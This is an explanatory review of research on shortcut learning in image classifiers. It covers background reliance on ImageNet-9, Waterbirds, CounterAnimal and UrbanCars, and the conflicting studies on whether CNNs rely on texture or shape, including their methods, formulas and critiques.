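The gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand measures how much accuracy a network loses when the background no longer suits the object. It was 6.0 points for the network trained on all of ImageNet and 14.3 points for the other, although both were equally accurate on the original photographs. Xiao and colleagues found that neither having more classes nor having more training images explained much of the difference.

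This is stronger evidence than the camera traps provide, because the object stays the same. Each class's backgrounds also appear about equally often in Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, so the gap can't come from some backgrounds being more cluttered in general. Some objects may still be harder to see against their new backgrounds.

Editing the photographs can itself lower accuracy, because cutting and pasting can leave rough edges and traces of the old background. Both networks scored about 20 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original photographs, but the network trained on all of ImageNet had already lost 14 of those points on Mixed-Same, where the new background suited the object. Attributing the whole drop to the background would therefore overstate its effect. Mixed-Same has the same editing faults as Mixed-Rand, so comparing the two removes most of the effect of those faults.

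A picture can contain a clue to what an object was even after the object is removed. A network trained only on objects against black correctly classified about 23% of images that showed only the background, probably because the size of the covered area revealed the size of the object. Plain black is also an unusual background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places its cut-out objects on black, white and random noise, which makes it possible to check whether the choice of background matters.

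Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that made the network predict the background's class. This figure depends on how many backgrounds they could try, and the test set could supply up to 3,600 from other classes. If each had an independent 0.06% chance of causing this error, 88% of objects would still have at least one that did. Real backgrounds vary much more in how often they cause it. The most misleading one from an insect photograph made a network label 52% of other objects "insect".

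"Noise or Signal" also concluded that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of images, based on how many images a network got right in the original but wrong in Mixed-Rand. Some of those failures must have come from the cutting and pasting, or from a misleading new background, so the share that needed the original background is probably smaller.

More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background changed. Training on Mixed-Rand images nearly removed the dependence on backgrounds. A network trained this way was only 15% accurate on backgrounds alone, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the test sets that contained the right object. It did somewhat worse on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

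### Waterbirds

ImageNet's links between objects and backgrounds were unplanned. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset in which they could set the strength of the link. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). The network had to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind had the matching background.

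| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |

In the test set, half of each kind of bird appeared on land and half on water. Because the researchers chose the backgrounds, waterbirds on land should be no smaller or darker than waterbirds on water.

Sagawa and colleagues scored each group separately and reported the lowest score, the *worst-group accuracy*:

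worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (accuracy on group g)

A standard ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, was 60.0%. The average was still high because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a point.

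The network had labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it was less accurate on new images. Worst-group accuracy also depended heavily on the training method, not only on the data. When the researchers stopped after a single pass through the training images, it was 6.7%, although average accuracy was still 93.8%.

Their remedy, group DRO, trains a network to reduce its error on whichever group has the highest error. Combined with a strong penalty on large weights and an adjustment for small groups, it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%. The method requires a group label for each training image, and these labels are rarely available outside artificial datasets.

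### Retraining the last layer

A natural reading of the 60.0% is that the network had learned about water and forests instead of birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this was wrong. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested each one with the usual backgrounds and with plain grey ones. (Their paper swaps landbirds and waterbirds when listing the group sizes, but the dataset is the same.)

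| Training images | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of backgrounds match the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had never trained on a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, and it misclassified most of the images in its worst group. Without retraining, it was 94% accurate when the backgrounds were removed, so it could already recognise the birds.

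A low worst-group score does not by itself show that a network learned a link from the dataset under study. The network in the last row was trained on Waterbirds images with grey backgrounds instead of scenery, so it couldn't have learned from them to link water with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy was only 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained with 95% matching backgrounds. The grey-background network may have learned the link from ImageNet, or scenery of any kind may have lowered its accuracy after it trained on so many images without any.

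Kirichenko and colleagues then tried to repair the ordinary network by replacing only its last layer. A network of this type turns an image into a list of features, and its last layer gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained the new layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

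A simple example shows how this can work. Suppose a network answers "waterbird" when this score is positive:

score = w₁ × bird + w₂ × background

The bird feature is 1 for a clear waterbird, 0.3 for an unclear one, and negative for landbirds. The background feature is 1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for plain grey. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, a clear waterbird on land scores 0.5 and is classified correctly, but an unclear one scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and is misclassified. Both are classified correctly on grey. Reducing w₂ to 0.1 raises the unclear bird's score on land to 0.2, which corrects the mistake without changing either feature.

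Real networks have thousands of features, but the example is plausible. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores on Waterbirds images were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The failing network already represented the bird, so its low worst-group accuracy reflected how it weighted its features rather than which features it had learned. Like the background rule for cows and camels, it used the animal but relied on the background in unclear cases.

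ImageNet contains many birds, so the network may have learned to recognise them before it trained on Waterbirds. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When the top half always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and got every mismatched image in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still recover the bottom half with high accuracy when it contained other digits or clothes, but not reliably when it contained a car or a truck. A strong enough shortcut can therefore keep a network from learning the intended feature well.

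### CLIP and CounterAnimal

CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, can classify a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each label. It needs no training on Waterbirds, so it cannot have learned that dataset's artificial link between bird and background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) still reports a similar weakness. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Captioned pictures on the web probably show most waterbirds on water.

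In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on CounterAnimal, a dataset of unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site for wildlife sightings. One group of photographs shows the animals in common surroundings and the other in less common ones, such as polar bears on grass (an example from *SwordBench*, 2026). Wang and colleagues measured reliance on the background by how much accuracy fell between the groups. CLIP models did notably worse on the less common backgrounds, while the change had "limited influence for ImageNet models".

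On their project website, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, Wang and colleagues describe this difference as surprising. Part of it may come from how they grouped the photographs. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) report in *Concept Regions Matter* that the groups were based on CLIP's own accuracy. Choosing backgrounds on which CLIP fails will tend to make it look worse than models that weren't used to choose them. Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about older tests, whose makers usually chose images using ImageNet models.

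Other comparisons favour CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) tested whether models could tell pictures of an object from pictures that contained only something associated with it. CLIP did better than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. But some of the misleading pictures came from a list of known artefacts in particular datasets, so this test may in turn have put other models at a disadvantage.

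Agarwal and colleagues also examined whether the background caused CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal. They divided each photograph into regions, hid each region in turn, and measured how much this weakened the match with CLIP's chosen label. They counted an error as caused by the background if the regions important to the match lay mostly outside the animal.

| | Common backgrounds | Less common backgrounds |
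|---|---|---|
| Photographs misclassified | 32.1% | 46.6% |
| Share of errors that were background-driven | 6.2% | 7.3% |

By this count, background-driven errors affected about 2.0% of the photographs with common backgrounds and 3.4% of those with unusual ones, so they explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Differences in pose may have caused some of the errors. Flamingos, for example, tended to have different poses in the two groups.

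This is a good reason to doubt that the background explains the whole gap, but the method probably underestimates the background's effect. Suppose CLIP uses a jaguar's spots to narrow the answer down to a jaguar or a cheetah, and dry grass then leads it to choose "cheetah". The spots would be the most important region, so the method would not attribute the error to the background, even though a different background would have prevented it. The unclear waterbird in the example above is a similar case.

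Agarwal and colleagues made a dataset, COVAR, to test backgrounds directly. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to put each object on 20 different backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with little or no fall for some classes and more than 50 points for others. People gave the edited pictures an average rating of 4.86 out of 5 for how well they preserved the object. But people may not notice changes that affect a network, and this comparison has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, in which Xiao and colleagues gave objects suitable new backgrounds. One network's accuracy fell by 14 points in that test, so some of CLIP's 23.8-point fall may also come from the editing.

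Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, removed backgrounds instead of replacing them. They used a program to outline the objects in a photograph, then classified each object separately, for example by cropping it and making everything around it grey. This improved accuracy on every dataset they tried, including Waterbirds and CounterAnimal. However, one of their methods for choosing among the outlined objects kept the one that the classifier matched most strongly to the correct label. Because that method needs the correct label, its results don't show how well a classifier would do by itself.

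According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), newer models that answer questions about pictures may also rely on the background even when the object is absent or hard to make out.

### More than one shortcut

Waterbirds has one misleading feature, but ordinary photographs can have several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. A network has to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture also has a city or country background and a second object, such as a stop sign or a cow. The background and the object each match the vehicle in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both conflict with the vehicle in only one image out of 400.

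Li and colleagues found that remedies for one shortcut often made networks rely more on another. This may be because a network makes up for a lost clue by giving more weight to one that remains. If an engineer balances only the backgrounds, the background stops being useful, but the stop sign or cow still matches the vehicle 95% of the time.

Last-layer retraining has a related difficulty because it needs examples of every combination of features. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that it works much less well when several misleading correlations split the data into many small groups.

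Li and colleagues also found a new shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the validation photographs of cartons do. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Much of this fall may be unrelated to the carton shortcut, since the average probability that the network assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, and a watermark also covers part of the object.

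The carton photographs provide better evidence. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on them by 40 points, and covering part of a carton would hardly make it easier to recognise. The largest version of CLIP tested also gained 16 points on cartons. Watermarked cartons appear in LAION, the web collection it was trained on, so training on two billion pictures did not prevent the shortcut.

It is not always clear whether a remedy has strengthened another shortcut. Training a network on pictures repainted in other styles is one way to reduce its reliance on texture. For a network trained this way, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points instead of 40, which suggests a stronger shortcut. But accuracy over all classes fell by 17.3 points instead of 26.7, which suggests a weaker one. The network was also less accurate to begin with, at 60.1%, so neither comparison is entirely fair.

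### Benchmarks that disagree about the remedy

Engineers usually use benchmarks such as Waterbirds to compare methods for reducing a classifier's reliance on backgrounds. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that these benchmarks rank the methods differently. In published results for 22 methods, last-layer retraining came first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark. In the paper's own table of results, a different method came first on Waterbirds, so the winner varied even on a single benchmark.

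Bell and colleagues proposed three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different remedies should get different scores, and benchmarks with a similar kind of difficulty should rank the remedies similarly. To measure the kind of difficulty, they compared an ordinary network with one trained to give small groups more weight:

K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | ordinary network) ]

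Both probabilities are for test images from the worst group. If K is well above zero, discouraging the shortcut helps, so the shortcut probably caused much of the difficulty. If K is near zero or negative, the images are probably hard for other reasons. As a check, Bell and colleagues replaced the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey, and K fell as expected.

Waterbirds met all three requirements, but the tested version of ImageNet-9 met none, because ordinary networks did about equally well on all its groups and the remedies had similar scores. That version contained the original photographs, so this result doesn't count against Xiao and colleagues' comparison of Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand.

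K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which helps explain why the two benchmarks rank methods differently. On NICO++, the best method had a worst-group accuracy of only 37.8%, and giving small groups more weight made the correct answers less probable. A method that reduces the influence of a misleading background has little to correct there. Bell and colleagues therefore advise engineers to measure K on their own data and choose a method based on results from the benchmark with the closest K.

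## Texture or shape: one question, opposite answers

Tests of shape and texture give conflicting answers about whether networks have the supposed fault at all, while benchmarks for background reliance differ on which remedy works best. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) found that networks usually classify objects by their surface and people by their outline. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the same kinds of network differently and concluded the opposite. In 2026, another team changed the test again and found, like the 2018 paper, that networks relied more on texture than shape.

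Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) slide small filters across an image and combine the responses over many layers. Researchers commonly assumed that the early layers detect edges and the later ones assemble them into parts and then whole objects. But in some experiments, CNNs could still classify images after researchers scrambled the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture.

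### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture from photographs of objects by reducing them to black silhouettes or edge drawings. Four CNNs did much worse on these than people did. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed because the silhouettes and drawings were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made conflict images, which look more like photographs but have the shape of one class and the texture of another.

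They used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The texture pictures for animals were close-ups of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the object side by side, such as bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

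To combine the pictures, they used style transfer, which relies on the internal responses of a trained network. Let F_ik be the response of filter i at position k in one of the network's layers. The responses themselves, position by position, represent the content of a picture. Its style is represented by the Gram matrix:

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

Each entry of a Gram matrix measures how strongly filters i and j respond together, summed over the whole picture, so it doesn't record where the responses occurred. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its content matches the photograph of a cat and its Gram matrices match those of the elephant skin. This produces a cat-shaped figure covered in grey wrinkles. ResNet-50 gave one such image a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and nearly all the remaining probability went to two other animals, neither of them a cat.

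Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these images. Ten people saw each one for about a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. The researchers summarised the answers in a ratio:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of images that a person or network labelled by shape, and N_texture is the number labelled by texture. The ratio leaves out images that received any other label.

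| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

When shape and texture suggest different labels, these networks usually choose the one that matches the texture. In an ordinary photograph, both suggest the same label, and the ratio doesn't measure how well a network would classify the photograph using only one of them.

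Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the networks may be taking a shortcut by using texture. If so, this shortcut differs from relying on a copyright tag. Fur is a fairly stable feature of cats, so relying on it is not by itself a sign of dataset bias. A network that does so would rarely misclassify real cats, because they don't have elephant skin.

### Training on repainted photographs

To find out whether training on ImageNet had caused the preference, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. They called the result Stylized-ImageNet. They needed a faster form of style transfer for so many images, and chose one that uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each filter's responses. Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022), in *BiasBed*, write it roughly as follows:

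F_new = σ_painting × (F − μ_photo) / σ_photo + μ_painting

This gives the photograph's responses the same average and spread as the painting's, and a second network turns them back into a picture. Because the paintings were chosen at random, an object's surface no longer helped to predict its class, but its larger outlines mostly remained.

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The researchers had used different kinds of style transfer to make the training pictures and the conflict images, so the network learning the quirks of one method could not explain the difference. They also checked that small patterns were no longer enough to identify the objects. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% when trained and tested on ImageNet, but 10.0% when trained and tested on the stylised version.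 The accuracy of an unrestricted ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the training data, rather than the design of the networks, had caused the texture bias. Their experiment is good evidence that one design can come to prefer either texture or shape. They also claimed that shape-based features carry over well to ordinary photographs, because the network trained on stylised pictures had a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ImageNet. The evidence for this is weaker, because they had started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and it may have kept some of what it had learned there.

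The paper prompted many other methods for reducing texture bias. Kalischek and colleagues compared six of them, including training on stylised pictures, with ordinary training. They trained ten networks with each method and tested them on six datasets. Accuracy changed a lot even late in training. On edge drawings, ordinary networks averaged 32.4% at each network's best point in training and 22.7% at the end. Researchers who used test scores to choose when to stop training could therefore report an improvement of almost ten points without a better method.

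In a formal significance test across all six datasets, no method differed significantly from ordinary training. The individual scores nevertheless support the 2018 result. Training on stylised pictures raised accuracy on conflict images from 22.0% to 53.4%, with a standard deviation between runs of less than one point. Accuracy on edge drawings rose from 22.7% to 59.8%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 73.8% to 56.0%.

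The significance test did not detect these differences because it uses only the methods' ranks on each dataset. With seven methods and six datasets, two methods' average ranks must differ by about 3.7 places for the difference to be significant. Stylised training had an average rank of 2.4 and ordinary training 4.3. Even if stylised training had come first on all six datasets, the gap would have been only 3.5 places. Kalischek and colleagues warn that the lack of a significant difference does not prove that two methods are equally good.

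### The same photographs, trained on differently

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the part of ImageNet training that produces the preference for texture. They first tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture, using Navon figures, in which many copies of a small letter form a large one. The large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture, so naming the shape and naming the texture involve the same 26 letters. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn the large letter.

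They then tested the effect of cropping. Engineers usually train on a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as small as 8% of its area, enlarged to full size. A small piece of a cat photograph often shows fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Next, they went back to random crops and added other changes one at a time. Each row of this table includes the changes in the rows above it.

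| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Labelled by shape | Labelled by texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Random colour changes | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Colour changes, blur and noise applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
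| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Shape bias more than tripled, although every network trained on the same collection of photographs. That makes it hard to blame ImageNet for the original shape bias of 19.5%. Hermann and colleagues attribute the preference for texture mainly to data, but they count cropping and blurring as changes to the data. Engineers could reverse the preference without collecting new photographs, though accuracy on ordinary ones fell by 5.5 points.

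The networks' design mattered less. Replacing convolution with attention, a mechanism that weights each part of an image according to its content, lowered the shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%. The networks still contained the shape information. A simple classifier using AlexNet's internal responses could identify the shape in 77.9% of conflict images, while AlexNet's own answers matched the shape in only 19.3%.

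### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues objected that conflict images test the wrong thing. A network may follow the texture in such an image because the texture is more conspicuous, yet still classify ordinary photographs well without it. They also made three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues carried out the test. The texture pictures contained colours and pieces of shape as well as texture. Style transfer spread the texture over the background, so it covered much more of the image than the object did. The human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

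The objection about icons could explain some of the human score but none of the networks' scores. The objection about the background is more serious, and researchers could test it by confining the texture to the object. The remaining objection is partly about the definition of texture. Geirhos and colleagues defined it as a pattern whose statistics are the same throughout a region, and explicitly included a crowd of bottles. Burgert and colleagues would call the outline of each bottle a local shape.

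For their own test, they took 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories and weakened one feature at a time. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape, then did the same with a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people each saw one version of each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written category names.

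The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Disrupting local shape did more damage than reducing texture in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But when the team trained the same design on satellite photographs, reducing texture did much more damage.

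As in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the training method made a large difference. A modern recipe with stronger augmentation and longer training raised the 28% to 62% without changing the model's design.

Some of the gap between people and networks comes from the scoring. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%. When they took the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy under local shuffling, up from 28%. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, rose from 65% to 75%, about the same as people. Local shape still mattered more than texture for both networks.

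It is less clear that the 6 by 6 shuffle measures the use of shape. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide. In the 2018 study, a network that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, without information about their arrangement, had a top-5 accuracy of 86.4% on ImageNet. Only about 2% of patches that size lie inside a single tile after a 6 by 6 shuffle, compared with about 43% after a 3 by 3 shuffle. The rest contain a seam between tiles. A network that matched medium-sized patterns in any arrangement could therefore do fairly well on the large tiles and very badly on the small ones, much as ResNet-50 did.

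Such a pattern might be an eye with some fur around it. Burgert and colleagues would probably call it a local shape, while Geirhos and colleagues contrasted *global* shape with everything more local. Burgert and colleagues themselves suggest that the networks in the 2018 study may have been responding to local shape. If so, the two papers describe similar behaviour under different names, although their titles contradict each other.

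### Can people recognise the conflict images?

In a footnote, Geirhos and colleagues mentioned that many of their conflict images seemed hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* by asking 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in a sample of the images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. The 95.9% shape bias of people in the original study may therefore be partly due to textures they could not identify, since someone who sees a cat covered in an unknown pattern has little choice but to answer "cat".

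The networks did even worse on these images. When they could choose any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, CNNs on average named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. These figures rose to 20% and 30% when Kim and colleagues allowed only labels from the 16 categories. Restricting the labels can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If a network's top guess is "rabbit", which is not among the 16, the test uses its highest-ranked permitted guess instead. If that is "cat", the network is credited with recognising a cat.

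Kim and colleagues also criticised the shape-bias ratio because it ignores how often a network's predictions match either the shape or the texture. A network whose predictions match the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network with matches in 80% and 20%.

The ratio can also rise when a network gets no better at using shape. Hermann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to tell which way up a photograph was, then retrained only its final layer to label ImageNet classes. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on labels from the start. The two networks labelled almost the same share of images by shape, 14.2% and 13.5%, but the first labelled only 29.8% by texture, compared with 48.2% for the second.

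Researchers still use the conflict test. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of one design both to label images and to model what images generally look like. As they gave the second task more weight, shape bias rose to nearly 70%. They think this is because a model of whole images has to get the overall shape right. They also cite earlier work in which blurring the input to an ordinary classifier reproduced part of such models' apparent advantage. Blurring weakens texture, so it could raise the ratio in the same way as the training on rotated photographs.

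### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS from 6,000 photographs in 20 classes. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. For the shape classes, a program isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew its contours in white on black. For the texture classes, it cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained. The researchers then removed unclear images by hand.

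They scored networks by the rank of the correct label among all the labels the network could give:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i

N is the number of images and r_i is the rank of the correct label for image i. A correct first guess counts as 1, a correct second guess as 1/2, and a correct hundredth guess as 1/100. They calculated separate sensitivities for shape and texture, as well as a preference, which is one sensitivity divided by the sum of both. They recommend reading the preference only alongside the sensitivities.

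People found the new images much easier to recognise, naming 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on these images, which is almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those more accurate on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

To validate the benchmark, Kim and colleagues predicted how five kinds of training would affect a model's preference for shape. They expected four to increase it and the fifth, adversarial training, to have no effect. Adversarial training uses images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. The REFINED-BIAS results matched all five predictions. With the conflict images, however, the measured preference shifted strongly towards shape after adversarial training and did not change significantly after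 training designed to promote shape.

This validation depends on the expectations being correct, and the one about adversarial training is open to dispute. The lack of a significant effect from shape training is also weak evidence against the conflict images, because that group contained only three networks. A significance test on so few networks can easily miss a real effect, and Geirhos and colleagues had measured a rise from 22% to 81% in a single network.

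REFINED-BIAS also measures something different from the conflict test. None of its images contains two competing cues, so it can't show which cue a network would follow. It compares how well a network recognises the contours of clocks with how well it recognises the surface of strawberries, and the balance depends on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues added classes with less distinctive shapes or textures, the preferences became inconsistent.

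Their own accuracy figures partly match the 2018 result. People did better on shapes than on textures, but CNNs averaged 46% on shapes and 63% on textures. People and CNNs might really rely on different cues. The difference might also arise because white lines on black look less like a photograph than patches of strawberry do, the problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to make conflict images.

### Matching the damage

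When researchers remove a feature, the drop in accuracy depends on both how much the network relies on that feature and how thoroughly they removed it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argued that Burgert and colleagues (2025) had not separated the two. The measurements in the 2025 paper support this. A bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape.

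Even those percentages are not comparable, because they come from different measures. When Jiang and colleagues moved a photograph sideways by five pixels, its score for preserved shape dropped sharply, although the object was still easy to recognise. To measure both kinds of damage on a single scale, they proposed the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which is based on how well the pictures still separate into categories.

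A fixed set of formulas, with no trained network involved, first turns each photograph into a long list of numbers. The numbers describe how much brightness and colour vary at different scales in different parts of the picture. Standard statistical methods then compress the lists and find up to 15 combinations of numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the undamaged photographs. Let z_i be the resulting description of photograph i, μ_k the average for category k, μ the overall average and n_k the number of photographs in category k. Then

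S_B = Σ_k n_k ‖μ_k − μ‖²

S_W = Σ_k Σ_{i in k} ‖z_i − μ_k‖²

J = S_B / S_W

SDI = 1 − J_damaged / J_clean

S_B measures how far apart the categories are and S_W measures how spread out each one is, so J is large when the categories form tight clusters that are far apart. The published formula adds a tiny constant to S_W to avoid dividing by zero. If J is 2.0 for the clean photographs and 0.5 for blurred ones, the SDI of the blur is 0.75. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as separate as before.

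Jiang and colleagues reduced texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which stretches a picture unevenly. They applied both at many strengths and compared networks' accuracy at equal SDI. All five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. They concluded that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, at least under these two treatments.

They attribute this to matching the damage, but the change of treatments may have mattered more. They also report results without matching, at one typical strength of each treatment. Even in those results, ResNet-50 kept less accuracy under blur (64%) than under distortion (72%), as did three of the other four CNNs. Researchers could test the effect of matching by calculating the SDI of the shuffled and filtered photographs from the 2025 study and comparing results at equal SDI values.

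Gaussian blur is also less selective than the bilateral filter. Burgert and colleagues found that it left 66% of the shape in a photograph, while the bilateral filter left 80%. Some of the accuracy CNNs lost under blur may therefore be due to weaker edges.

The index also has problems, because many of the numbers behind it describe particular places in the picture. Bending a photograph moves a dog's ear and changes those numbers, even if the dog is just as easy to recognise. The SDI would then overstate the damage from distortion, and a mild distortion would be matched with a severe blur. Networks would do worse on the blurred photographs whichever feature they relied on. One could check for this by calculating the SDI of the five-pixel shift, which ought to be close to zero.

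Another problem is that the method uses the same 800 photographs to find the combinations that separate the categories and to measure J_clean. Each photograph's compressed list can contain up to 512 numbers, which is enough to separate the categories partly by chance. In the extreme case where all 512 numbers are random and unrelated to the categories, the method would still give a J of about 1.9 on the photographs used to find the combinations, but only about 0.02 on new ones. The new photographs would then have an SDI of 0.99 even though they were undamaged.

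Real descriptions do differ between categories, so the effect would be smaller, but part of the SDI may still measure how far a picture has moved from its original version rather than how much category information it has lost. Using separate photographs for the two steps would solve this. Jiang and colleagues tried three other measures of separation and found broadly similar trends. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the treatments, the networks, the dataset and the features behind the index.

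### One rule, three results

The conflict test measures whether a network follows shape or texture when the two indicate different classes. Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when they weaken a feature. Jiang and colleagues measured the loss when each feature is damaged by about the same amount. The same decision rule can appear to favour texture in the first test, shape in the second and texture in the third.

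Suppose a photograph contains ten units of information about its category in the object's shape and ten in its texture, and a network scores the correct label as follows:

score = shape + 1.5 × texture

An ordinary photograph scores 10 + 15 = 25. The network is right if this score is higher than the top score among the wrong labels, which is spread evenly between 0 and 25 across photographs. Its accuracy is therefore the photograph's score divided by 25.

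| Photographs | Score of the correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 + 15 = 25 | 100% |
| Half of the texture removed | 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 | 70% |
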